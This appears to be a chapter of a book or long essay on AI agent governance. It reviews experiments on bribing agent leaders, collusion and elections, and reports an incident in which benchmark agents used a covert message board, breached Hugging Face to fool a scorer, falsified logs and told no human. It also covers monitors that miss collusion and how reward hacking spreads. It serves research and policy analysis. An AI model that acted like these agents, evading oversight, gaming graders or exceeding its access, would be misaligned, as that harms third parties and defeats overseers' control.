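Putting one agent or institution in charge of enforcement reduces free-riding, but it also gives violators an enforcer to win over. An employer that owes hundreds of reviews may find it easier to influence the enforcer than to carry out the reviews.

The most direct method is bribery, a payment for a particular favour such as closing the applicant's complaint. Enforcers can also be captured slowly, without a deal. An auditor that depends on employers for its fees, or a regulator whose staff talk to employers every week and almost never to applicants, may come to accept a two-minute review as normal. Ownership gives the most complete control, because a recruitment platform that keeps the only log and hears the complaints is itself the enforcer and doesn't need to influence one.

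Experiments with AI agents have mostly studied bribery. Slow capture is hard to observe in simulations that last 15 or 20 rounds.

### Paying the leader

Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 bribery games, adapting a design that Muthukrishna and colleagues had used with people in 2017. Five agents play for 15 rounds, and one of them is the leader throughout. Each round, every agent receives 10 points, which it can keep, put into a common pool or, in some versions, offer to another player with a private note. The leader sees what everyone contributed, accepts or rejects any payments, and then fines whoever it likes, up to a limit. An agent's earnings for the round are:

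10 − own contribution + rate of return × total contributions − payments made + payments received − fines

The rate of return is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, which gives agents the same reason to free-ride as in the earlier public goods games. The points a leader takes as fines disappear, which lowers the group's total.

Every agent in a game ran on the same model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. One version of the game allowed only fines, a second also allowed payments, and a third added a scripted briber that never contributed and offered the leader 1 point every round. In half the games, players could see all past contributions, offers to the leader, responses from the leader and fines.

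All the agents had instructions to maximise their own earnings. Some leaders had no other goal, some were also responsible for the group's combined earnings, and some had to put the group first if the two conflicted. Baltaji and Varshney also varied how much the leader could fine, and ran each combination 20 times. The table gives the group's average earnings per round. A group in which nobody contributed or paid a fine would earn 50, and one in which everybody contributed everything would earn 125 on average.

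| Model | Leader's goal | Fines only | Payments allowed | With a briber | With a briber and disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Own earnings | 92.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Own and group earnings | 84.8 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Group first | 97.2 | 91.8 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own earnings | 83.3 | 73.7 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own and group earnings | 75.1 | 72.4 | 60.2 | 56.5 |
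| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Group first | 65.6 | 63.2 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

Allowing payments lowered earnings in every row, but for Claude the drop was statistically significant only when leaders had no responsibility for the group. Earnings fell for different reasons in the two models.

### Favouritism and wasteful fines

GPT-5.6 Luna leaders went easier on agents that offered them payments. When leaders cared only about their own earnings and nothing was disclosed, a free-rider that offered nothing lost 7.7 points in fines on average, and one that offered a payment lost 1.8. Contributing all 10 points costs an agent 3, 5 or 7 points, depending on the rate of return. A fine of 7.7 therefore makes free-riding unprofitable. If a 1-point payment reduces the fine to 1.8, free-riding costs only 2.8 points and becomes profitable again. (The fines are averages across all the versions, so the margin in any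 one version would differ.)

A leader could take a payment and fine the payer anyway, so it gained nothing in that round by being lenient. It may have expected leniency to bring more payments, and the members' behaviour fits this. After an offer that brought no fine, they kept offering payments and free-riding in 75–83% of cases. Refusing bribes was evidently quite effective, as members whose offers were declined contributed 1.2 to 2.9 points more in the next round.

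Telling leaders to put the group first didn't remove the favouritism. These leaders fined free-riders 2.3 points if they offered nothing and 0.7 if they offered a payment. Even the higher fine was less than the cost of contributing. Members chose whether to offer payments, so some of the difference could reflect other traits of the agents that offered them, but the difference appeared at every level of contribution.

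Claude Haiku 5.5 agents almost never offered payments, and their leaders didn't favour the few that did. The leaders instead had trouble deciding how much to fine. When payments became possible, leaders that cared only about their own earnings raised fines by 26%, including on members that had offered nothing, and contributions fell by 16%. Adding the scripted briber made this worse. Ordinary members contributed as much as before, but the group lost 13 points a round. About 8 of those came from the briber's missing contribution, and most of the other 5 came from extra fines. The briber was scripted to free-ride, so fines could never make it contribute. An honest enforcer can therefore do considerable damage by repeatedly fining an agent that doesn't respond.

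Like the earlier pool games, these test a norm and not a right.

### When disclosure teaches people to cheat

Openness, the usual remedy for corruption, lowered group earnings in all six rows of the table when a persistent briber was present, and significantly in five. GPT-5.6 Luna members could see that an agent which contributed nothing and paid the leader 1 point a round went unpunished. Under leaders that cared only about their own earnings, these members halved their contributions, from 6.3 points to 3.2, and offered the leader nine times as much as before. Claude members rarely copied the bribes, but under two of the three kinds of leader they contributed less once they could see a free-rider, even though the leaders were fining it.

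The members couldn't replace the leader, overturn a fine or leave the group, so they could respond to what they learned only by contributing less or starting to pay bribes too. Without a scripted briber, disclosure lowered earnings by 7% for one kind of GPT leader, raised them by 9% for one kind of Claude leader and made no significant difference for the other four. Baltaji and Varshney also disclosed everything at once, so it is unclear whether seeing other members free-ride or seeing a corrupt leader did more harm.

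Seyedin and colleagues found some benefit from openness in their games with a manager. When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok agents never promised more than they gave. When punishment was anonymous, they overpromised in 2.0–4.3% of messages. Qwen agents broke about 21% of their promises either way. These effects are small and come from five trials per condition. The two studies are still compatible, because agents can learn from visible punishment that cheating is penalized and from visible bribery how to avoid the penalty.

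If the rule protects a right, giving the information to people who can use it is better than keeping it secret, because the applicant can't challenge a closed complaint she never hears about. Publishing a list of employers that skip reviews without penalty would mostly encourage other employers to do the same, unless a regulator or tribunal could reopen the cases.

### Splitting the enforcer's job

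A bribe is worth paying only if the enforcer can deliver something in return. In the bribery game, the leader could choose any fine for any member. If software had applied a fixed fine for each missing point, bribing the leader would have achieved nothing. The governance graph offers this protection, but software can't determine whether a review was genuine, so somebody still needs discretion over the applicant's claim.

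Several proposals divide that discretion among separate bodies. In *AgentCity* (2026), agents make the rules, software carries them out and humans judge disputes. Each branch sees different information; the judges, for example, can read the audit trail and the voting record. They can't give orders to the other branches. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes a similar division and would keep each overseer in a different institution from those it oversees. Ruan illustrates this design with a hypothetical financial settlement system. It relies on a token from Ruan's own foundation, so Ruan has an interest in promoting it.

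Separating duties can fail even if nobody breaks the formal boundaries. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) points out that even an uncompromised policy engine will reach a false verdict if it relies on false evidence. Its design therefore requires trusted components to attest to the evidence, which makes those components the next target for a briber. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that if agents can approve one another's requests, separation amounts to self-approval. For example, if the employer's agent can ask a second agent from the same vendor to confirm that a review took place, the confirmation is weak evidence that it did.

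*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) reports the only direct experiment, and its results are discouraging. The experiment simulated three governments made up of AI agents. One had separate executive, legislative and judicial branches, one concentrated power in the executive, and one had an elected parliament and a planning commission. An AI judge then checked each run for core corruption, such as bribery, embezzlement and favouritism.

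| Model | Separate branches | Concentrated executive | Parliament and planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 42% | 75% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These results don't establish that separating powers causes corruption. Each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs, and the governments also had different economies and numbers of agents. The one with separate branches had the most agents, which gave the judge more chances to find at least one corrupt act. Its branches were also mostly descriptions in the agents' instructions. The result does suggest that telling an agent it is an independent court is a weak safeguard. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru also found that light measures, such as a charter that banned bribes, didn't reliably prevent severe corruption.

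The body that decides the applicant's claim should therefore be separated from the employer in a way that software or law can enforce. For example, the employer's agents could have no way to send that body payments or private messages.

### Elections, rotation and audits

The members of a group could also vote to remove a corrupt enforcer. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande et al., 2026) tested elections among agents that shared a renewable resource for up to six cycles. In groups of eight, four agents were candidates, with personalities that could range from altruistic to competitive. The candidates published plans each cycle, and the other four agents elected one of them leader. The leader's plan guided the group, but the leader couldn't fine anyone.

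Groups with elected leaders harvested 55% more in total than groups without leaders, and 17% more than groups with fixed leaders. However, the fixed-leader average gives equal weight to all four leader personalities, including competitive leaders, whom a sensible body would not appoint. Elections mainly protected groups from being stuck with a bad leader. When GPT-4o agents were told to be truthful, groups with a fixed leader who cared about the group harvested 221 units, compared with 179 for groups with elected leaders and 101 for groups with a fixed competitive leader.

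That protection depended on what the voters knew. Only the leader saw the true harvest figures, and the others relied on the leader's report. When the candidates leaned towards selfishness, allowing GPT-4o agents to deceive one another reduced the harvest from 171 units to 122. Voters will find it hard to remove a dishonest enforcer if they rely on its own account of its work.

Seyedin and colleagues held elections every five rounds, and the manager kept the job in all 27 elections in single-model groups and in 44 of 48 in mixed groups. This was partly because the challengers split the opposing vote, which a yes-or-no vote on the manager would prevent. The mixed groups were also already cooperating almost all the time, so voters may have had no reason to want a change. Neither election experiment tested whether agents would vote out an enforcer that was visibly taking bribes.

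Elections can also create new reasons for corruption. When the manager earned no salary, only Claude and Qwen agents offered private deals to win votes. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents also did so once the job paid 5 tokens a round. The parties kept only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace.

A more basic problem is that the people whose rights are at stake may not get to vote. If employers and vendors elected the enforcer on the recruitment platform, they could reasonably prefer a lenient one, and the applicant would have no vote. Somebody who represents applicants should therefore be able to start proceedings to remove the enforcer without the approval of the platform's members.

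Rotation makes a bribe less useful, because the briber must also pay the next enforcer. It also leaves less time for regular contact to turn into dependence. In the experiments by Seyedin and colleagues, rotating the manager every round made little difference to agents' gains. Averaged over the six models, each agent gained about 299 tokens under rotating managers, 302 under fixed ones and 295 under elected ones. But each group consisted of copies of one model, so a bribe that persuaded one manager would probably persuade the next. A useful rotation would change both the model and the operator, though it would lose some experience.

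None of these experiments included an outside auditor. In principle, the deterrence condition applies to enforcers too. If a checker earns $50 for each review it lets the employer skip, and an auditor re-examines one in twenty cases, being caught would have to cost the checker at least $1,000. To protect the auditor from gradual capture, a regulator could choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on all employers.

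### When the enforcer owns the platform

None of these remedies works well if one company controls the records that judges, voters and auditors rely on. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this in their simulated town by dividing its ten agents among three organisations and letting one organisation host the platform. The host blocked crimes, kept the only log and decided every complaint. When the host was honest, nobody committed a crime.

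They then scripted the host to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from the log and filed false reports against the other organisations' agents. Over five runs, its agents committed 71 crimes. The host upheld none of the 42 genuine complaints but all 55 of its own false reports, each of which got an innocent agent sanctioned.

In a decentralised version, every organisation kept its own copy of the record. An action took effect only if every organisation except the actor's own accepted it, and a similar rule applied to proving a report. The same cheats then produced no crimes and no false convictions. This strongly supports never letting an organisation judge its own agents, although only one organisation cheated. The design also gives each organisation a veto over the others' actions, which a dishonest one could use to obstruct a competitor. Hyland-Wood and colleagues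 didn't test that.

The agents didn't recognise or resist the corrupt host. The other organisations' agents kept filing complaints, 3 on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded, and nobody proposed removing any of the host's agents. People who depend on a platform therefore can't count on their agents to notice that it is cheating them. The test also concerned a norm against crime and included no compensation for victims. The applicant would benefit from a similar system only if somebody such as the regulator kept a copy of the record for her.

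### Who controls the protocols

Control can also lie in the technical standards that every platform uses. The Model Context Protocol sets out how agents connect to outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, examine who governs it. Anyone can propose a change, and the maintainers publish notes of their meetings. But a board of large paying members, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, decides on budget, strategic investment and membership. User groups have no formal place in the process, and a person harmed by a decision about the protocol has no procedure for challenging it.

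A technical choice can limit what people can do, even if it forbids nothing. Google still allows ad blockers in its Chrome browser, but it replaced the interface they used with one that limits how many filtering rules they can apply. Google gave security and performance as its reasons, but it also sells advertising. A protocol for AI agents could similarly make it easy to send a rejection but provide no standard way to request a human review. Each company would then have to build its own, and many wouldn't.

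Users may not notice such a loss if the service improves. Volunteers once maintained public blocklists of spammers, and anyone on a list could see the criteria and argue about them. Large email providers later replaced much of this with private filters, and the industry's main forum on delivery standards restricts its membership and keeps its proceedings closed. Users now get much less spam in their inboxes, but small senders have lost most of their ability to contest filtering decisions.

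From these and two other cases, Gamba and colleagues derive three conditions for keeping technical choices open to challenge:

- **Public observability.** Outsiders must be able to see what the system does without the owner's cooperation.
- **Independent infrastructure.** People must be able to act on what they learn using systems that the owner doesn't control.
- **A formal way to object.** Somebody must have to hear a challenge and be able to change the decision.

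Openness alone doesn't satisfy these conditions. Chrome's documentation accurately describes its new interface but doesn't help anyone change it. Gamba and colleagues similarly criticize transparency that shows people how they are constrained but gives them no way to challenge it.

The agent protocol is in a better position than that comparison might suggest. Its specification is openly licensed, anyone can run their own software with it, and many of its choices could still change. But most agents run on services whose providers decide which tools they can reach, so an independent alternative may be of little use to most people. Giving user groups a seat on the board would help only a little, since the companies could easily outvote them. A right to challenge decisions before an independent body would be more useful, both for the protocol and for the registries and marketplaces that agents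 must use.

Companies may also respond to a rule by making the same choice elsewhere in the process. After European rules required automated investment advisers to assess how much risk a client could take, some firms kept their discretion by designing short questionnaires and choosing the default funds. A good rule about human review in an agent protocol could fail in the same way if each platform decided what the reviewer saw on screen.

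### Competing enforcers

Having several enforcers can make bribery too expensive. Suppose an employer saves $2,000 by skipping ten reviews, and each enforcer will ignore this for $800. With one enforcer, the bribe is profitable. If three enforcers can independently open a case, the employer must bribe all of them, and the $2,400 total is more than it saves. Competition also lets people switch to another enforcer. When the company behind Adblock Plus began charging large advertisers to let their ads through, users who objected could switch to uBlock Origin, which had no such scheme.

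But an employer that can choose its supervisor needs to bribe only that one, and it may not need to bribe anyone, because platforms that compete for employers' business have a reason to offer the least demanding checks. Certification has the same weakness, because a company can hire the most lenient certifier.

Much therefore depends on who chooses the enforcer. With the early spam blocklists, email operators who wanted protection chose which list to use, and senders couldn't pick a more lenient one. The lists tended to be too harsh instead, and some blocked whole ranges of addresses, including those of innocent senders. If applicants chose where to take their complaints, enforcers might similarly lean too far towards applicants, so employers would need a way to appeal.

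Neither the bribery games nor the election experiments gave violators a choice of enforcer, so nobody knows how readily AI agents would search for a lax one. An agent could probably compare the penalties and past rulings of every platform much faster than a compliance department. A sensible precaution would be to let the applicant complain to any competent enforcer and to keep the employer under that enforcer's authority until the case ends, even if the employer moves its vacancies to another platform.

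## When agents and their monitors cover for one another

Competing enforcers help only if at least one of them is willing to enforce the rule. Agents may also help each other break a rule, or keep quiet about violations, without anyone bribing them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents did both.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The incident began during a test in which OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark that requires each agent to break into a target program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone, without access to the internet or to one another. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and those 198 include 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

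Some agents found that they could leave messages for others in an internal service meant for downloading software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the intrusion into Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

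Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer didn't actually read transcripts, so an agent could have passed by simply submitting its answer.

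This case does not fit the deterrence condition well. The agents expected a check, but the task was impossible and following the rules meant certain failure, so they tried to defeat the check.

### What the agents knew, and whom they told

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Many had more than one motive. Wijk and colleagues didn't check these classifications in detail.

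Very few agents objected. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

No agent alerted a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to reach a person and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

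However, the agents acted unselfishly toward peers who were also cheating. Instead of free-riding, they shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and some gave up their remaining chance of passing to run a risky experiment for the others. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent pressed it to honour its commitment.

OpenAI attributes the incident partly to having trained its models to collaborate through an official tool. In rare cases, agents in training also improvised their own channels, and the training reinforced this. Nearly all the agents involved ran on one model with this history, so the incident doesn't show that agents in general will side with their peers. In later tests, OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

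The agents broke a norm by leaving their assigned task, and their intrusion also violated rights. Hugging Face had a claim against unauthorised access, and so did the users whose private data the agents copied.

### The rules they made for themselves

The agents quickly made rules for working together. An agent could claim ownership of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. Another agent announced a countdown for vetoes, then uploaded its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked it.

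Other agents ignored requests to hold off, and one gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys for this purpose, but one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

These rules mostly made the cheating more efficient, but they once protected an outsider. An agent with access to somebody else's email account wanted to write to the owner of a private dataset, and asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first obeyed. Neither the owner nor Hugging Face could use the veto, so the owner was protected only because an agent happened to object.

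### How late people noticed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An agent using an earlier message board, and forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | An alert that responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
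| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of the internal service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in the research systems | They investigated and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 July until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a worried customer. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and notes that OpenAI still hasn't published the exact prompt it gave the agents.

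A single controller ran every agent, held the logs and could stop the test at any time, which should have made enforcement easy. But the outside company the agents had attacked was the first to shut them out. This is a good reason to have an enforcer with its own records and the power to act on them, even where one organisation runs all the agents.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This change may matter more than better detection, since staff had already found the message board on 27 June and let the test continue.

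### Investigating agents with one of their own

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The researchers didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule it out. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, although OpenAI would have had to share its raw transcripts with a competitor's model.

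The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 in which agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, apparently all in small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

### Monitors that recognise collusion and hold back

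A monitor can let colluders off without being loyal to them. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) put three, five or seven agents in a simulated company chat. Two of them had a secret role and had to identify each other in public, without knowing how many others shared it. The rest were told to do their work and flag anything suspicious.

Gemini 2.5 Pro agents found each other in 70% of groups of three and 37% of groups of seven, compared with 25% and 3% for random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 agents never succeeded unless the researchers told them what kind of approach to use. With that help, Claude agents succeeded in 60–90% of trials.

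The ordinary agents flagged nobody. Kaushik and colleagues also tested dedicated AI monitors, set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent agents. These caught only 17–45% of the pairs that Gemini agents had formed without guidance. Describing the typical behaviour to the monitors raised this to 27–54%. On a platform with 1,000 agents, including ten such pairs, a monitor that caught 45% of the pairs would find four or five of them and wrongly flag 49 innocent agents.

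In a second experiment, one agent publicly invited another to join it in taking a victim's points, and a third agent acting as a police officer could fine the inviter. The officers recognised vague invitations as attempts to collude in 81–99% of cases, but fined the inviters less than those who made open invitations. When officers held back, they said it was because the invitation was deniable. Their caution is reasonable, but it gives colluders an advantage, because an accomplice needs less certainty to join in than an officer needs to punish.

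The officer couldn't have deterred them anyway. Each successful colluder ended with 80 points, compared with 40 for staying honest, and the maximum fine was 35.

The monitors were either unable to recognise the collusion or unwilling to punish on ambiguous evidence, and neither experiment shows a monitor deliberately protecting a colluder. The unwillingness to punish is easier to fix, since monitors could investigate doubtful cases further instead of issuing a fine. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may be better both at finding partners to collude with and at catching colluders.

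### When honest agents speak up

Other agents can sometimes stop a violation from spreading before any monitor acts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Much like Ozer and colleagues, Vaid gave the agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 94% of those that saw a cheat listed as accepted work in their team's shared record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 agents never cheated, and they reported the faulty test all 84 times they saw an accepted cheat.

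Catching cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. They could see a method that worked, even if they could also see that the reviewer had rejected it.

Warnings from honest agents were more effective. When one agent cheated and nobody commented, 61 of 80 agents cheated too. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. In networks of 256 agents, 12% were cheating after three rounds when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

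But the warning had to come early. Once a cheat was recorded as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Vaid had also planted the honest agents, which made up a quarter of each network, and a real platform may not have that many.

Davide Paglieri and colleagues observed both cheating and resistance to it in a 2026 case study of AI research swarms, large groups of agents working on research. According to Baltaji and Varshney's summary, open channels let cheating spread but also let honest agents see the fraud, organise against it and enforce norms.

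Nothing similar happened on OpenAI's message board, although all its users could read it. One likely reason is that agents usually found the board while looking for a way around an impossible task, so it mostly attracted agents already willing to cheat. An open channel is much more useful if agents with no reason to cheat also read it.

### Remedies from cartel law

People have fought collusion for much longer, and Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, work out how their methods might apply to AI agents. Besides penalties, their main proposals are these:

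| Remedy | How it would work | What it requires of the agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leniency | The first colluder to confess avoids punishment | They know they are colluding, fear punishment and distrust their partners |
| Whistleblower rewards | An agent earns a bounty for a report that proves true | They want the bounty |
| Audits | Inspectors examine records at random or after a warning sign | No particular motive, but they must be unable to falsify the records |
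| Structural measures | The platform limits messages, hides rivals' bids or mixes different models | No particular motive, but they must not find another channel |
| Separate oversight | Those who run the agents don't control detection or penalties | Nothing |

Leniency has worked well against companies. The truck maker MAN revealed a European cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined the other members. Suppose two sellers each gain $10,000 by colluding, and each faces a $30,000 fine if caught. If both stay silent, the authorities have a 10% chance of catching them, so each expects to keep $7,000. A seller that confesses first gives up its gain but pays no fine. If the other confesses first, a silent seller loses $20,000 overall. A seller should therefore confess if it thinks the other is more than 26% likely to.

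This depends on distrust, but two copies of one model may each expect the other to decide as it does, and both are better off if both stay silent. An agent may also collude without realising it, or may not exist long enough to be punished. Idowu and colleagues add that agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect the benefits.

It would be better to offer leniency to the companies behind the agents, because those companies have money to lose. For instance, a regulator could reduce the assessment vendor's fine if the vendor revealed that the employer had invented its reviews. But leniency should never cancel what a violator owes to the holder of a right. The applicant should still get her review and the vendor's records, no matter which company confesses.

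**Whistleblower rewards** might attract agents that pursue a score, but could also encourage false accusations. Idowu and colleagues suggest dedicated agents that watch for collusion and don't compete with the others. These would have less reason to lie about a rival, but might report too much if they were rewarded only for reports. OpenAI's agents probably lacked other things more than bounties. It would have been easier to start by giving them a visible way to reach a human and an instruction to use it, though Kaushik and colleagues' ordinary agents had such an instruction and still flagged nobody.

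**Audits and structural measures** are safer to rely on because they don't depend on an agent's conscience or fear. They still need maintenance, because agents can get around them, as they did with OpenAI's isolation. Limiting messages can also silence the honest agents whose warnings worked in Vaid's experiments. A platform could restrict what agents say to one another but let each agent contact an outside enforcer through a channel that other agents can't read or block.

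Removing the reason to cheat may be simpler than any of these. When Vaid added a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI could similarly have let agents report a task as impossible without counting the report as a failure.

**Separate oversight** is relevant to OpenAI's delay because the company wanted the test results, watched the agents and decided whether to stop them. Nobody has shown that combining these roles caused the 27 June decision, but an independent team would have had less reason to keep the test running.

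### When coordination defends a right

Idowu and colleagues describe collusion as "undesired" cooperation, which leaves open who must object to it. Suppose that the recruitment platform forbids applicants' personal agents to compare scores. Forty agents secretly compare them anyway, discover that the vendor gives lower scores to people who have cared for relatives, and agree to withhold their applications until the vendor stops. Their coordination breaks a rule and benefits the people they serve at the vendor's expense. A monitor that looks for secret coordination could flag these agents as readily as sellers fixing a price.

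Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem. One way to make monitors better at handling it is to test them on innocent groups that look guilty. The test in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) includes agents that coordinate honestly in private and agents that refuse instructions to collude. Without such groups, a monitor could score well by flagging every private conversation.

The forty applicants' agents might exchange messages that look just like a cartel's, so better testing won't settle their case. The important difference is what the other side loses. Price-fixing deprives customers of a competitive price that the law protects, whereas the vendor has no right to hide an unlawful deduction. An adjudicator therefore has to ask whose rights the coordination harms or protects, as well as whether it broke the platform's rules. If the platform both defines collusion and runs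 the monitor, it will probably count the applicants' agents as colluders.

Sharing evidence with a regulator, a tribunal or a body that represents applicants should therefore never count as collusion, whatever the platform's terms say. Joint refusals to deal are harder to protect, because sellers could also describe a price-fixing pact as self-defence. A published ruling would give the forty agents a better defence, as it would for job sites that suspend the same employer, but the agents' principals might miss the jobs while waiting for one.

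## Whether human rights would hold among stronger AI systems

The forty applicants could pressure the vendor because its customers needed candidates, and a regulator could help the applicants because companies have to obey it. Most of the applicant's protections depend in this way on people having something others need or fear. If AI systems became far more capable than people at everything, everyone could end up like the applicant who has no agent and can't punish anyone. People's homes, savings and lives would then be safe only if AI systems chose to protect them.

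Some writers think stronger AI systems would uphold human rights out of self-interest. The evidence for and against this view comes from game theory and historical comparison, not experiments with AI agents, but it does concern rights that people hold.

### Why AIs might protect people who can't protect themselves

*Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) argues that once robots are vastly more capable than people, sharing a law with them will matter more to people than whether they are weak or have the right values. Robin Hanson, an economist, had asked students what sort of robots they wanted in the future, and most preferred weak ones that would stay low in status. Experts at a workshop were happy with powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson compares the question to choosing a country to retire to, where people look for low prices and protection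 from theft and violence rather than for feeble inhabitants or particular values. He expects that if robots keep the peace with people through the same law that they use among themselves, people could live well on their savings without any skill to sell.

Hanson didn't explain in detail why robots would keep people inside that law. Katja Grace, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, worked out a possible reason:

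1. AIs with different goals gain from owning things and making deals, so they need protection from one another.
2. Law gives them this protection if most of the powerful members commit to siding with anyone who is attacked.
3. An AI that wants to rob a weak group, such as humans, must persuade a majority to break that commitment at the same time. Anyone it approaches could report it.
4. Even a successful robbery sets a precedent. Those who took part must worry that a smaller majority will rob them next.
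5. Humans therefore keep their property, although they couldn't defend it themselves.

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* compares the position of humans among stronger AI systems to that of Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the law and seize that wealth, but this would raise only about $3,000 per American, and property owners everywhere would wonder which state would be next.

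AIs' fear of being robbed next would protect people less the more people own. Suppose AIs can seize everything people own without a fight and share it in proportion to what each AI already has. If people hold 1% of all wealth, each AI becomes about 1% richer and should refuse to take part if the precedent adds more than 1 percentage point to its own risk of losing everything. If people hold 90%, each AI becomes ten times richer and should refuse only if the added risk is more than 90 points. The fear would therefore protect people well once they owned very little, but badly when AIs first became strong enough to rob them, because people would still own nearly everything.

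Grace also asked how much of the law's current stability comes from human traits that AIs may lack. Nobody organises a majority to rob left-handed people, but this may be due to ordinary kindness rather than fear of the law.

### Many small players

The Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised technology, makes a related case in *Welcome New Players*. It regards civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, since institutions combine the knowledge of people who pursue different goals. It would rather bring AIs into that arrangement than put a single AI in charge. An AI that is a small part of this world needs the services of many others, so it has an interest in upholding the rules that let it deal with them. The model is the US Constitution, which sets institutions against one another to prevent tyranny rather than trying to guarantee good rulers.

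Trying to build a single ruling AI could also be dangerous before anyone succeeds. If a nuclear power believed that a rival was about to take over the world with one, it would have a reason to attack first.

Foresight concedes that its arrangement could collapse if one entity grew nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post that also promotes the institute's grants, lists further dangers of a world with many AIs, including the spread of biological weapons and failures to cooperate. It also warns that a single controller could make one set of values permanent. The post claims only that the option with many AIs deserves more attention, which seems fair.

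An interest in other players' services would give AIs a reason to keep dealing with one another, but not to include people who have no useful service to offer.

### Giving AIs rights to make people safer

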